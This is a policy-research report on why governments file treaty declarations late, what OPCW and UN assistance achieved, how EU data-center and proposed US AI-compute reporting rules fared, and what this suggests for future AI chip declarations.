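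The chemical declarations for 2024 fit the theory that governments file late because they lack administrative capacity better than the theory that they fear disclosure. Of the 41 governments with Schedule 2 or 3 plants to forecast, 10% filed late, compared with 35% of the other 49 that had something to declare. If the groups did not really differ, a gap that wide would appear by chance roughly one time in a hundred. The governments with the most commercial secrets to protect, including those of China, Germany and Japan, filed on time. If fear of disclosure caused most delays, they should have been among the most likely to file late.

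Two-thirds of the governments that were late for 2024 also missed the next deadline, compared with about one in seven of those that had been on time. This rules out bad luck as the main explanation but is consistent with both theories, because understaffing and a minister's lack of interest can both last for years.

Wealth alone does not prevent late filing. Kuwait and Bahrain, both rich, were among the eleven governments more than a month late, and so was Indonesia, which has a very large civil service. India, much poorer per head than Kuwait, filed on time. Having an office that deals with chemical plants all year may matter more than the national budget, but these are too few countries to be sure.

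Syria is the clearest case for the second theory because it had a great deal to hide. The American delay fits neither theory well. The government had ample capacity and, as far as anyone can tell, no wish to hide its industry. It also faced almost no consequences. Other parties resented the delay, but the United States kept its vote.

Resolution 1540 partly avoids the problem of governments choosing easy treaties, because most states had no part in choosing it. By 2016 far more states had banned making chemical weapons, which the CWC requires, than transporting them, which only the resolution requires. Adding transport to a list of crimes takes almost no extra capacity, so the gap seems to support Downs and colleagues. But the number of states with a transport ban had more than doubled since 2011. If the increase reflects new laws and not just better searching by the 1540 Committee's experts,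 governments were catching up without any penalty, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect.

### Who reports on torture

Missing reports have a longer history under human rights treaties, and researchers have studied them there with better statistics. The Convention against Torture requires a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. A committee of ten independent experts examines the reports. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, collected every report to the committee and built a dataset that follows each party up to 2011.

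Governments owed 506 reports between 1988 and January 2012 and sent 313, or 62%. Of those, 19 arrived on time, 107 were less than a year late, and 65 were more than five years late. In June 2011, 30 of the 147 parties had never sent a first report, and Somalia's was twenty years overdue. Average delays grew over the period, although governments that had not been reporting eventually began to. European governments had the best record, while those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa had the worst.

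Creamer and Simmons then looked for the characteristics that make a government more likely to report. They found that:

- a government reports more often when more of its neighbours do;
- institutional capacity raises the chance of a report, especially if the country has a national human rights institution, an independent public body that monitors rights;
- commitment to human rights also raises it;
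- a recent move to democracy lowers it.

The result on capacity supports Chayes and Chayes less firmly than it appears to, because a country that creates a human rights institution gains people who know how to write reports but probably also cared more about human rights to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may reflect both capacity and commitment. A study of chemical declarations would have the same problem if it measured capacity by the number of staff in each country's National Authority.

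Neither theory includes the effect of neighbours. Governments may copy each other because they are unsure how seriously to take a deadline, or they may feel more exposed once most of the region has filed. Neighbours also tend to share a language, an income level and regional organisations, any of which could make them report at similar rates. National laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention show a similar regional pattern. All Eastern European parties have complete basic laws, but fewer than half of the African parties do.

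The torture convention also allows a rough version of the test that compares a government with itself. Its reporting record is worse than those of the treaties on racial discrimination, women's rights and children's rights, although many of the same governments belong to all four. Their foreign ministries are no weaker when they report on torture, but those reports cover police, prisons and asylum, which governments have more reason to be vague about. This is the best evidence here that willingness matters independently of capacity. It isn't conclusive, because the treaties have different members and figures on abuse in prisons are hard to collect.

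New democracies are less likely to report, but their reports are more thorough and admit more failings. A new government may be glad to describe its predecessor's abuses. Creamer and Simmons scored each report on how openly it admitted problems and how well it answered the committee's earlier concerns. They did not score accuracy because they could not check it.

Reporting can also spread without any penalty. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes how the UN asked its members in 1956 for voluntary human rights reports every three years. Forty-one states, half the membership, replied in the first round, and 67 replied in the second. Cold War quarrels and a cursory review then made the exercise pointless. An earlier request for annual reports had drawn so few replies that the UN dropped it after five years.

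### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, allows the clearest comparison between a report due once and a report due every year. Each party must describe its controls within a year of joining and then report its arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat, shows that 94 of the 116 governments that owed an initial report had sent one by late August 2026. That is 81%, although the presentation gives 85%. Only 70 of 115, or 61%, had sent the annual report for 2025.

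| System | Report due once | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | all but one party had sent an initial declaration by the end of 2024 | 102 of 193 parties sent an annual declaration in 2024; many others may have owed none |
| Resolution 1540 | 185 of 193 states by March 2026 | voluntary; about 100 updates in nine years |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 94 of 116 parties by August 2026 | 70 of 115 for 2025; 78 of 113 for 2024 |
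| Convention against Torture | 117 of 147 parties by June 2011 | 122 of 147 parties had at least one periodic report overdue |

First reports outnumber later ones in every system, so the pattern is not limited to weapons of mass destruction. The gap under Resolution 1540 exists partly because updates are voluntary, but the Arms Trade Treaty makes both kinds of report compulsory and still has a gap of about 20 percentage points. That gap will narrow somewhat as late reports arrive. The reporting rate for 2023, for example, has risen from 57% at the first conference after the deadline to 72% now.

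Measured at the first conference after each deadline, the reporting rate fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017, and has stayed between 54% and 64% since. The current rates, which include late reports, fall from 87% for 2015 to 61% for 2025, mostly because governments have had more years to send the older reports. Over the whole period, the number of governments that owed a report rose from 61 to 115. The figures show no sign that the membership as a whole becomes more punctual with experience, which counts against the idea that delays fade with time. However, the arrival of new members may be masking improvement among older ones.

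Between 19 March and late August 2026 the secretariat received eleven overdue annual reports, covering years from 2017 to 2024, all from three of the smallest administrations, the Bahamas, Samoa and the Seychelles. It is hard to see what these governments would have gained by hiding their arms imports for years and then revealing them within a few months. Too few officials, or officials with other priorities, would explain the delays better. The presentation gives no reason for the catch-up.

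Governments also reveal less than the totals suggest. Nijs reports that 30% of the annual reports for 2025 are not public, compared with 8% for 2015. Control Arms, a campaign coalition, told the treaty's August conference in *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) that 68% of parties had filed for 2024 when it did its analysis, but only 23% had sent a report detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent. So about two-thirds of the governments that filed did not meet the coalition's standard. A staff shortage could explain a thin report, but not why a government would finish a report and then keep it private.

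### Reports, controls and wealth

These studies measure reporting, but a government that reports well may still control dangerous goods badly. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments presumably had the strongest will and ability to stop such exports. Any count of laws or reports would have placed both countries near the top.

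The evidence from human rights treaties is more encouraging, but it might not carry over. Creamer and Simmons (2020) find that governments that report start out no better at respecting rights than those that don't, and that their practices improve as they go through repeated reviews. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, another study by Creamer and Simmons, suggests that this could happen because reports give people at home information they can use to press for change. Newspapers cover the reviews, and campaign groups submit their own accounts. Governments send chemical declarations to The Hague through an encrypted channel, so the public at home is unlikely to read them. Any improvement would have to come from inside the government, as officials learn what their country makes and trades.

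Statistical work on Resolution 1540 has a further problem if it uses the 1540 matrix to measure a country's controls. The Committee's experts fill in the matrix partly from laws they find online. Rich governments are more likely to publish their laws in searchable form, so a correlation between wealth and controls could partly reflect how easy the laws are to find. The experts also draw on national reports, so a government that reports more can get a higher score without having better controls. A correlation between reporting and controls might therefore exist only because both measures rely on the same reports.

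The effects of wealth, industry and administrative skill are also hard to tell apart. The 1540 Committee has recorded far more measures in the Western group than in Africa, but the groups differ in all three respects. Only 21 governments filed their chemical declarations late for 2024, too few to separate the effects of characteristics that usually occur together. Kuwait and India are informative because they break this pattern, but few countries do.

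Tracking the same governments over time would reveal more about why they file late than comparing different governments in a single year. The OPCW's lists show when each government filed, so a researcher could check whether a government's punctuality changed after it passed a law, hired staff or lost its one experienced official. Its wealth and the size of its chemical industry would barely change in the meantime, so they would be unlikely to explain any change in punctuality.

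## What OPCW and UN assistance achieved

Outside help has led to many draft laws against chemical weapons but far fewer enacted ones. The OPCW's biggest effort was a plan of action that began in October 2003 and had a deadline of November 2005. Comparing the periods before and after the plan gives a rough test of whether the help worked, but the results have more than one possible explanation. Help under Resolution 1540 is harder to judge because the 1540 Committee's briefings give the number of requests for help but not how many were met.

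### The 2003 plan of action

The plan came out of the treaty's first review conference in May 2003. According to Spence, the conference asked governments that had not yet reported on their laws to do so by the next regular session, that October, and to describe any problems and any help they needed. The parties adopted the plan at that session.

The plan required each government to name a National Authority and then set target dates for its legislation. Governments had to pass the laws, including criminal penalties, by the parties' annual conference in November 2005 and send the OPCW the full text. They could ask the OPCW or other parties for help at any stage. The OPCW reported each country's progress by name, which countries had asked for help, and what help they had received. At the 2005 conference, the parties were to review the results and decide whether to do anything about governments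 that had fallen short.

By 17 October 2005, 107 governments had asked the OPCW for help, and all had received some. The OPCW had made 65 technical assistance visits, and other governments had made 11. The OPCW had also held 27 workshops and training courses and helped 78 governments with the text of their laws. It had received 152 drafts from 92 governments, though some had sent the same bill several times as it changed.

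| Date | Parties | Complete laws | Increase | Increase in governments that had reported their measures | Drafts the OPCW had written or reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2002 | 145 | 39 | – | – | 16 |
| Oct 2003 (plan adopted) | 154 | 51 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Nov 2004 | 166 | 52 | 1 | 2 | 65 |
| Oct 2005 (deadline a month away) | 174 | 59 | 7 | 9 | 152 |
| 2006 | 181 | 72 | 13 | 7 | – |
| Aug 2007 | 182 | 77 | 5 | 8 | – |

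In the two years before the deadline, the share of parties with complete laws rose only from 33% to 34%. This was partly because membership grew by 13%, as the OPCW had begun a second plan in October 2003 to persuade more countries to join. But new members explain only a little of the poor result. Even if all 59 complete laws belonged to countries that were already members by then, the share among those countries would have risen only to 38%.

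The timing of the visits matters more, because 41 of the 65 took place in 2005, too late for most of the countries concerned to pass a law by October. Thirteen more governments had complete laws by the following year, the largest increase in the table. Some of those laws probably resulted from help the OPCW gave before the deadline.

The larger problem is that there is no comparison group. Governments chose whether to ask for help, and those that asked may already have been working on a law. The year before the plan is also a poor baseline, because 12 more governments had complete laws and 24 more had reported their measures that year, and no later year came close to 24. The review conference's request of May 2003 may explain some of these reports. The number of governments that had reported grew by about nine a year from May 2000 to October 2002 and by about seven a year from October 2003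 to August 2007. The plan did not speed up first reports, although it may have kept them from slowing further once the most willing governments had reported.

The plan clearly increased the number of drafts, but most did not soon become complete laws. Between October 2003 and August 2007, the number of complete laws grew by 26. Even if all 26 came from the 92 governments that had sent drafts, fewer than three in ten of those governments had finished almost two years after the deadline.

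The OPCW warned in 2007 that its figures would improve more slowly because more and more of the remaining governments had little money or staff for the treaty. The OPCW also expected some of them to pass only the parts of the law that mattered most to them. The later totals fit that forecast fairly well. Under the criteria in use since 2013, the number of countries with complete laws has risen by about two a year, while the number with only part of the basic law has gone from 35 to 36.

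Countries that received similar help went on to have different results. By mid-2004 the OPCW had sent assistance visits to Belize, Cambodia, Madagascar, Rwanda and Solomon Islands, around the time they were joining the treaty. By 2025 Belize, Cambodia and Madagascar had complete basic laws, Rwanda had part of one and Solomon Islands had none. The share with complete laws, three in five, is about the same as among all parties. Five countries are too few to measure the effect of a visit, but researchers could check many more using the OPCW's 2005 list of who received what help. They could compare governments that had a visit in 2004 with those that waited until 2005 and see which passed their laws sooner.

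### What each kind of help does

On a technical assistance visit, OPCW staff or outside experts travel to the capital and run a workshop for the ministries concerned, while also working on the draft law with government lawyers and meeting senior officials. In 2005 the OPCW judged its own visits effective, mainly because they brought together ministries that had not been talking to one another. It also named conditions for success that were outside its control. The government had to commit to a law first, involve every relevant ministry before the visitors arrived, ask for something specific and stay in touch afterwards.

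When a government sends the OPCW a draft law, the OPCW's lawyers check each clause against the treaty. They can also propose a first draft. Starting from the same text helps make national laws consistent, but some countries put the ban on chemical weapons in a general penal code, which has no room for a full set of treaty definitions. In the year to July 2025 the OPCW reviewed texts from six governments, far fewer than in 2005. Most governments that lack a law already have a draft, so demand for reviews has probably fallen.

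In a legislative review forum, officials from one country meet OPCW lawyers to go through the comments on their draft law and agree on what to do next. Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe each had one in the year to July 2025. Both agreed to revise their drafts, but at the end of that July both still had only part of the basic law in place.

The OPCW now puts more effort into persuading people to pass laws. In April 2025 it held a conference for 23 African parties without complete laws, where delegates practised arguing for a chemical weapons bill through role-play. It plans similar conferences for Asia and Latin America. Its Influential Visitors Programme brings decision-makers to The Hague. The July 2025 session was for the Marshall Islands, whose four delegates, including three members of parliament, discussed the country's bill and presented a timetable for passing it. The Marshall Islands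 joined the convention in 2004 and has no law on record, so a vote there would be some evidence that the programme works, although the OPCW invites only countries that are already close to passing a law.

Under the mentorship programme, an experienced National Authority exchanges visits with one that needs support. The recent pairs were India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. The OPCW expects "noticeable advancements" from these visits but has not yet reported any. Of the countries receiving help, Sri Lanka already had complete basic laws, Guatemala had partial ones, and Kenya had only a draft. India and the United States both needed years to bring their laws into force, so their officials may be able to advise on what can go wrong.

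The online reporting platform, launched in 2020, saves a government from starting its Article VII report from scratch each year. In 2025, 40% of replies came through it, up from 38% in 2024. The platform has not clearly increased the number of replies, which was 130 in 2018, 104 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted government offices, and 136 in 2025. It may help more by preserving a record when the responsible official leaves.

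The OPCW publishes what it did under each of these programmes, but it rarely follows the same countries for long enough to show what changed. For example, it credits its closer contact with Pacific governments for the update that led to Samoa's 2025 upgrade, but that contact may have improved only the record of what Samoa had done.

### Matching requests and offers under Resolution 1540

The OPCW gives most of its help itself, whereas the 1540 Committee mainly puts governments that need help in touch with those that offer it. UNICRI (2024) describes the Committee as a clearing house. A government fills in a template stating what it needs, which paragraph of the resolution the request relates to, and any related help it has already received. It can send the form to the Committee's chair or include the request in a national report or action plan. The Committee then passes the request to possible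 providers. A government might ask for lawyers to draft an export law, training for customs officers or equipment to detect radioactive material.

The Committee's Group of Experts also helps governments directly with paperwork such as national reports, action plans and requests for assistance. Help with the requests is useful because a country with very few trained officials may find the template too difficult, or struggle to describe its needs in the detail that a donor wants.

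In June 2025 the 1540 Committee had 33 requests for matching on record, from 24 states. Another 11 states had asked for the Committee's own help with a report or action plan. The chair told the Security Council how many requests there were but not how many had led to any help. At least 14 of the 33 must date from before 2020, because the Committee received at most 19 requests for matching between the start of 2020 and June 2025. It received six new requests in 2020 and four in 2021, and its figures show one request for matching in 2022, four in 2023, four in 2024 and none in the first half of 2025.

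Some old requests for assistance may already have been met. A donor may have trained a country's customs officers years ago without anyone telling the 1540 Committee. In a briefing in late 2024, the Committee mentioned feedback from only two governments. Without regular reports from both donors and recipients, it cannot know which requests to close.

There seem to be enough offers of help in number. By November 2025 the 1540 Committee listed 46 states and 20 organisations that offered help, twice the number of requests. Many of the offers may be out of date, however. In 2024 the Committee asked all UN members and 39 organisations to update them, but by August 2025 only two states and one organisation had replied with changes.

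Few governments ask the 1540 Committee for help. In 2016 the Committee had recorded fewer than half of the possible measures in 110 states, yet in 2025 only 24 states were waiting to be matched with a provider of assistance. The OPCW received requests for help from 107 of its 174 members in two years. It was offering its own staff and had set a deadline, and either could explain the difference. Governments may also see little point in applying to the Committee if they don't know whether earlier requests led to anything. In July 2025 the Committee posted new requests from Benin, which has no chemical weapons law on record, and Guatemala, which the United States is mentoring under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

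The Committee adopted new assistance procedures in November 2024 to share requests and deliver help faster. Its members had been discussing a draft since August 2023, and the new procedures replaced a version from 2018. Five new requests arrived in 2025, but that rise is too small to credit to the new procedures.

### The people who provide the help

The Group of Experts, which does most of the work on assistance, has been short of members for years. It had vacancies in March 2023, according to the 1540 Committee's meeting log, and in June 2025 the Committee was still discussing how to fill the remaining posts. That August, the chair asked the Security Council to make sure they were filled. The experts must also update the matrices of all 193 countries for the 2027 review, which will leave them less time for requests for assistance.

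The experts also cannot act on their proposals until the Security Council members on the Committee approve them under a no-objection procedure, in which a single member can hold a proposal up, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Some members have argued for less oversight. The Committee held no formal meeting between 2 December 2024 and 17 June 2025, although it had planned one for January. A new chair took over only at the end of May, and by August the Committee still had not adopted its work programme for the year to January 2026.

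A trust fund run by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs pays for part of the 1540 assistance. The Office briefed the Committee on the fund in October 2025, but the published summary gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shortage of money delays requests. In 2025 the Committee and its experts visited four states, at their invitation, to help with action plans.

Unstable funding in 2001 and 2002 also reduced the OPCW's outreach to countries outside the treaty, according to a paper that Spence quotes. Under the 2003 plan, the European Union and several members paid for specific projects, and 15 governments named experts ready to join visits. Demand was high enough that the OPCW wanted a deadline for requests so it could plan its staff's time.

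### Whether the deadline helped

The OPCW penalized no party for missing the November 2005 deadline. About two-thirds of the parties still lacked complete laws, so any vote to punish them would have needed support from many governments in the same position. The conference instead urged them to report on their progress, and a year later it extended that request. In 2007 OPCW officials asked the ambassadors of seven of these countries whether they could finish and needed help. The OPCW's members can suspend a party's voting rights, as they did to Syria in 2021, but the follow-up to the plan consisted of letters, meetings and offers of assistance.

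Even so, the deadline seems to have made governments more interested in help. The number of drafts that the OPCW had written or reviewed more than doubled in the last year before it, and the OPCW credited the target date with creating momentum. Governments moved fastest on steps that required little of them, such as setting up National Authorities, whose number jumped over the following year. Pressure also led governments to share information. Of the 105 parties that lacked complete laws in August 2007, 101 had told the OPCW what they were doing about it.

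The case against deadlines is that a government that misses one without consequences learns that the next one is not serious either. A government could also pass a weak law just to meet the date. The governments that had made the least progress already made the least use of the help on offer, and suspending them to enforce the date might have ended what contact the OPCW had with them.

Help without pressure has a poor record with the governments furthest behind. The 1540 Committee's recent letters and offers of help have not brought in a report from any of the eight states that have never filed. These states are probably the hardest cases, so their failure to file does not show that a deadline would have worked better. The 2003 plan combined a deadline, public lists of the states that were behind and a large amount of help, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

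Under the OPCW's current compromise, governments without complete laws to implement the convention set their own timetables, and the OPCW follows up on them. These timetables may be more realistic than a single deadline for everyone, but they are also easier to change, and other parties may not notice when a government falls behind.

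## Compute reporting rules already tried by governments

Governments that want figures on computing have so far asked companies for them. The largest attempt is in the European Union, where operators have had to report on every data center above a certain size since 2024. Nine months after the first deadline, about a third of the EU's estimated data centers had reported, and six member states had supplied no usable data. A US proposal to collect reports on large AI training runs and computing clusters lapsed before it took effect. A government would need much of the same information to file a compute declaration.

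### What the EU asks operators to report

The EU adopted its Energy Efficiency Directive on 13 September 2023, according to the EUDCA, the European data center industry's association. Its reporting rules cover data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW, roughly enough to run a few hundred of the chips used to train AI models. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission set out the details in a March 2024 regulation. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and reports on the previous year have been due every 15 May since then. Operators file through a national platform if their country requires it and otherwise report directly to a European database.

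Each report gives the site's name, owner, operator and location, much like a declaration of a chemical plant. It also gives the installed power, floor area, energy and water use, data traffic, and the capacity of the servers and storage.

The EU does not ask operators how many AI chips a site holds or what kind they are. The closest figure it collects is server capacity, which operators measure with tests designed for ordinary processors and report only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024. Consultants who studied the first reports for the Commission thought this measure might be too vague and might miss the performance of servers built around graphics processors, which do most AI work. Even a complete EU database would therefore not show how much AI computing power each country has.

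### The first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) reports that the consultants had data from 770 sites by 20 June 2025, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. Germany accounted for 335 of these sites. In the other 26 countries combined, the share of sites with data was 25%.

| Member state | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
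|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Denmark | 58 | 17 | 29% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |

Cyprus, Estonia, Slovakia and Slovenia also had no usable data. Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges, which the consultants could not use. Five more countries had only one or two reporting sites each.

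The 35% comes from dividing 770 reporting sites by an estimated total of 2,199, and neither number counts only the sites that had to report. The 2,199 includes sites of every size, and nobody knows how many are above the 500 kW reporting threshold. Of the 770, only 608 were known to be above it. The rest either were below it and reported voluntarily or under stricter national rules, or did not give their size. If half of the 2,199 sites had to report, the response rate among them would be about 55%. But the estimate comes mainly from an online directory that data centers join voluntarily, so the real total may be higher. The consultants also give two different totals for Germany, 456 sites in one table and 529 in another.

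No member state could give the consultants a complete count of its data centers. This is a more serious weakness than a missing form because a government that doesn't know which data centers exist cannot tell which have failed to report. India probably had the same problem with its chemical plants.

Coverage looks lower when measured by electricity. The sites that reported used an average of 19.8 million kWh each a year, about 15 TWh in total. The International Energy Agency put consumption by all EU data centers at 68 TWh in 2024, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site that took the figure from the Commission. The first round therefore covered a little over a fifth of the electricity. This estimate is rough because the two figures are for different years, the reported average contains errors, and the 68 TWh includes small sites that didn't have to report.

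### Rich countries with low response rates

Few of the countries near the bottom of the table lack trained officials. Sweden, at 7%, and Ireland, at 15%, are among the richest countries in the world, yet Ireland had struggled to set up a system for collecting the data. Of the six countries with no usable data, all but Cyprus belong to the Eastern European group, where every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has complete basic laws. Those five governments had shown that they could legislate for a reporting duty, but they did not get a working system for a new subject running within a year.

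According to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025), 21 of the 27 EU member states still lacked the national legislation needed for data center reporting at the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline. Three had not named the representative who controls access to the European database, so operators there could not file. Dietrich works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and sells research to their operators, so his account leans towards the industry's complaints, but the consultants' report supports much of it.

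Only two of the six national laws in force, those of Germany and the Netherlands, had penalties for failing to comply. These two countries had the highest and third-highest response rates, though France reached 50% without penalties. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that tracks the internet's environmental impact, knew of no consequences for failing to report when it reviewed the results. The possibility of a fine may have persuaded some operators, or the two governments may have been better at telling companies about the duty to report.

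Germany also shows that a late filer can end up with the most complete filing. It passed its law in November 2023 with a lower threshold of 300 kW, but it missed the deadline for submitting its data, as did the Netherlands. A tally on the day of the deadline would have ranked Germany among the worst performers. The United States had a similar record with its first declaration of chemical plants.

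### Companies that could not or would not answer

In the first round, 54% of the sites that reported were "colocation" data centers, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and other companies install their own servers. The landlord can read the electricity meter but often doesn't know what the servers can do, and its contracts may bar it from sharing what tenants tell it. Some landlords asked tenants to accept contract clauses requiring them to supply the data, but one told Dietrich that several large cloud companies and corporate clients had refused.

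According to Dietrich, several of the largest cloud companies refused to report to the database or to their landlords, and told landlords not to report on any building where they were the only tenant. They worried about confidentiality. The Commission promised to keep data on individual sites secret, but the Netherlands had passed a law to publish its reports and had posted all the first round's forms. Operators feared other countries would do the same.

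These refusals matter more for AI than the number of companies suggests, because large cloud companies own much of the hardware used to train and run AI models. In the first round, only 55 sites reported an installed capacity above 10 MW. Germany had 22 of them, France 16, Ireland four, and the Netherlands one, although many Dutch sites did not state their capacity.

Judging from the Dutch reports, Dietrich thought many companies running data centers for their own use had misunderstood the duty to report, perhaps because they believed the first deadline had moved to May 2025. Even Equinix, a large colocation company, got a definition wrong. It told its tenants to report how many transactions their servers handled per second for each watt of power, but the regulation requires transactions per second. By Equinix's measure, a small, efficient server could have outscored a much more powerful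 one. Another operator considered sending its tenants a general request for data, hoping nobody would reply.

Dietrich proposed that server operators report their capacity directly, under an anonymous identifier, with a threshold of perhaps 100 to 250 kW per company. This would avoid asking landlords for information they don't have. But it would be harder for a government to check a figure against a building, unless it kept the list matching identifiers to sites.

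### Errors in the reports

Most of the sites that reported filled in most of the form. About 97% gave usable figures for total energy use and 94% for installed power, though operators could leave out energy and water figures in the first round if they gave a reason.

The consultants found that about 77% of the sites had consistent figures on four basic checks. One check divided a site's yearly energy use by its installed power to get the hours it would have had to run at full load. Some sites came out above 8,760 hours, the number in a year, and others below 50. This check failed 183 sites. Likely causes include typing errors and confusion over units. The average installed power was 17,075 kW while the median was 1,287 kW, so a few very large entries, some of them probably wrong, distort the average.

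Some odd figures are genuine. A data center that opened in November may have run its cooling for weeks with few servers switched on, and would look very inefficient that year. The consultants are designing warnings that would appear as an operator types in an implausible number. These would catch misplaced decimal points, but not a company that consistently understated its capacity in every field.

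### The second round and the plans for 2027

The best evidence on the second round, which covered 2024 and was due on 15 May 2025, comes from the Netherlands. It published reports for 104 data centers, 24 more than the year before, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). The promise of publication therefore did not reduce the number of Dutch filings. The 104 data centers are between 36% and 57% of the Dutch total, depending on which estimate of that total is right (184, 194 or 289).

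In the second round of reporting, 27% of the Dutch data centres did not give their total energy use and the energy used by their computing equipment. These sites had 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the sites that gave the figures. A count of the forms received would not have shown this gap.

Later reporting figures are lower still. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* recounts a 2026 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, which found that the Netherlands had 186 data centers above 500 kW by late 2025. Only 44 of them had public figures for electricity use, and only 47 for water use. The reporters also asked for data in all 27 EU member states. Many authorities refused because they considered the information confidential or did not have it.

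Where operators send their figures directly to the European database, a national ministry may never see them. Even if most of a country's operators report, its government could still lack the figures it needs to write its own declaration. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the National Authority knows what its country's industry reported.

Tech Policy Press reported in April 2026 that the Commission adopted the confidentiality rule after industry lobbying. Ten legal scholars said the rule may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, and Lighthouse Reports has since filed a complaint under that treaty. If the complaint succeeds, the public will learn more about each site, but the cloud companies that refused to report because of confidentiality concerns will have a stronger reason to keep refusing.

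In September 2026, the Uptime Institute found that worries over confidentiality had compromised the second round and that the newly released data for 2024 was still of poor quality.

The Commission is nevertheless building on this data. On 21 September 2026 it announced a scheme that will rate each data center from A to G on its energy and water use, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have two months to object. The database will generate the labels automatically, and the first are due by 15 August 2027 for sites that have filed the required data. If a member state has not confirmed by 15 August that its data is complete, the old label can stay valid until 31 December at the latest, InfoCom reports. The labels will not show a site's total electricity use, but they may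 give operators a commercial reason to file, since customers can ask to see them.

### The American proposal

The United States came closest to asking for what a compute declaration would contain. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models or owning large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects the American chemical declarations, proposed detailed rules for these reports.

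The rules would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to do so within six months. They would also have covered any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, if its machines were linked by fast enough networks. Both thresholds measure computing, so they would have identified AI systems much better than the EU's 500 kW power threshold does.

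President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The government could rely on an existing law, which spared it the wait for legislation that had delayed its chemical declarations. It also had a department with experience of collecting industrial data, and few companies to ask. But the scheme rested on a president's order, so the next president could easily end it.

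### Gaps in law and gaps in effort

Some data is missing because nobody had the legal power to demand it. The clearest example is the 21 member states that had no national legislation in January 2025. Another is data centre landlords, who cannot require their tenants to report. New laws could fix both problems, though for the second they would need to place the reporting duty on the companies that own the servers.

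Other gaps come from a lack of effort. Naming a representative takes little more than a letter, yet three governments had not done it four months after the deadline. A government can make a first estimate of how many data centers it has without a new law, because large sites need building permits and grid connections. The consultants contacted authorities and associations in countries with little or no data and received one reply.

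The cloud companies' refusal partly reflects a gap in law, because most countries had no penalty for it. Germany and the Netherlands did have penalties, so any refusal that went unpunished there was a failure of enforcement. The American case involves neither problem, because the government chose to stop.

| Rule | Threshold | Legal power | Data due | Data arrived | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
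| EU, first round | 500 kW | EU directive and regulation; 21 states without national laws in January 2025 | 15 September 2024 | still incomplete on 20 June 2025 | 770 of about 2,199 (35%) |
| Germany, first round | 300 kW | national law with penalties | 15 September 2024 | after the deadline | 335 of about 456 (73%) |
| Netherlands, first round | 500 kW | national law with penalties | 15 September 2024 | after the deadline | 85 of about 192 (44%) |
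| Netherlands, second round | 500 kW | national law with penalties | 15 May 2025 | published by September 2025 | 104 of 184 to 289 (36% to 57%) |
| United States, proposed rule | 10²⁶ operations for a training run; 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster | Defense Production Act, through a presidential order | quarterly, once in force | never | none |

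## What the record predicts for AI compute declarations

If governments had to declare their AI chips, a handful of filings would cover most of the world's computing power, so the number of governments that had filed would be a poor measure of how much had been declared. The chemical record suggests that the United States could be years late if it had no law ready, that countries with a moderate number of chips would file incomplete lists, and that many with hardly any would send nothing. The comparison with chemicals is weakest on secrecy, because governments have stronger reasons to hide AI chips than most chemical plants.

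### What governments would declare

Researchers have proposed several versions of a compute declaration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition. Each member would have to register with a new treaty body any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

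The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the links between them, and serial numbers where available. Governments would have to file it within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty body had certified its destruction.

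The threshold of 16 follows from the draft's ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what leading models needed in 2025. A run of that size would take about two years on 16 H100s, so the owner of a smaller cluster would have little practical chance of breaking the ban.

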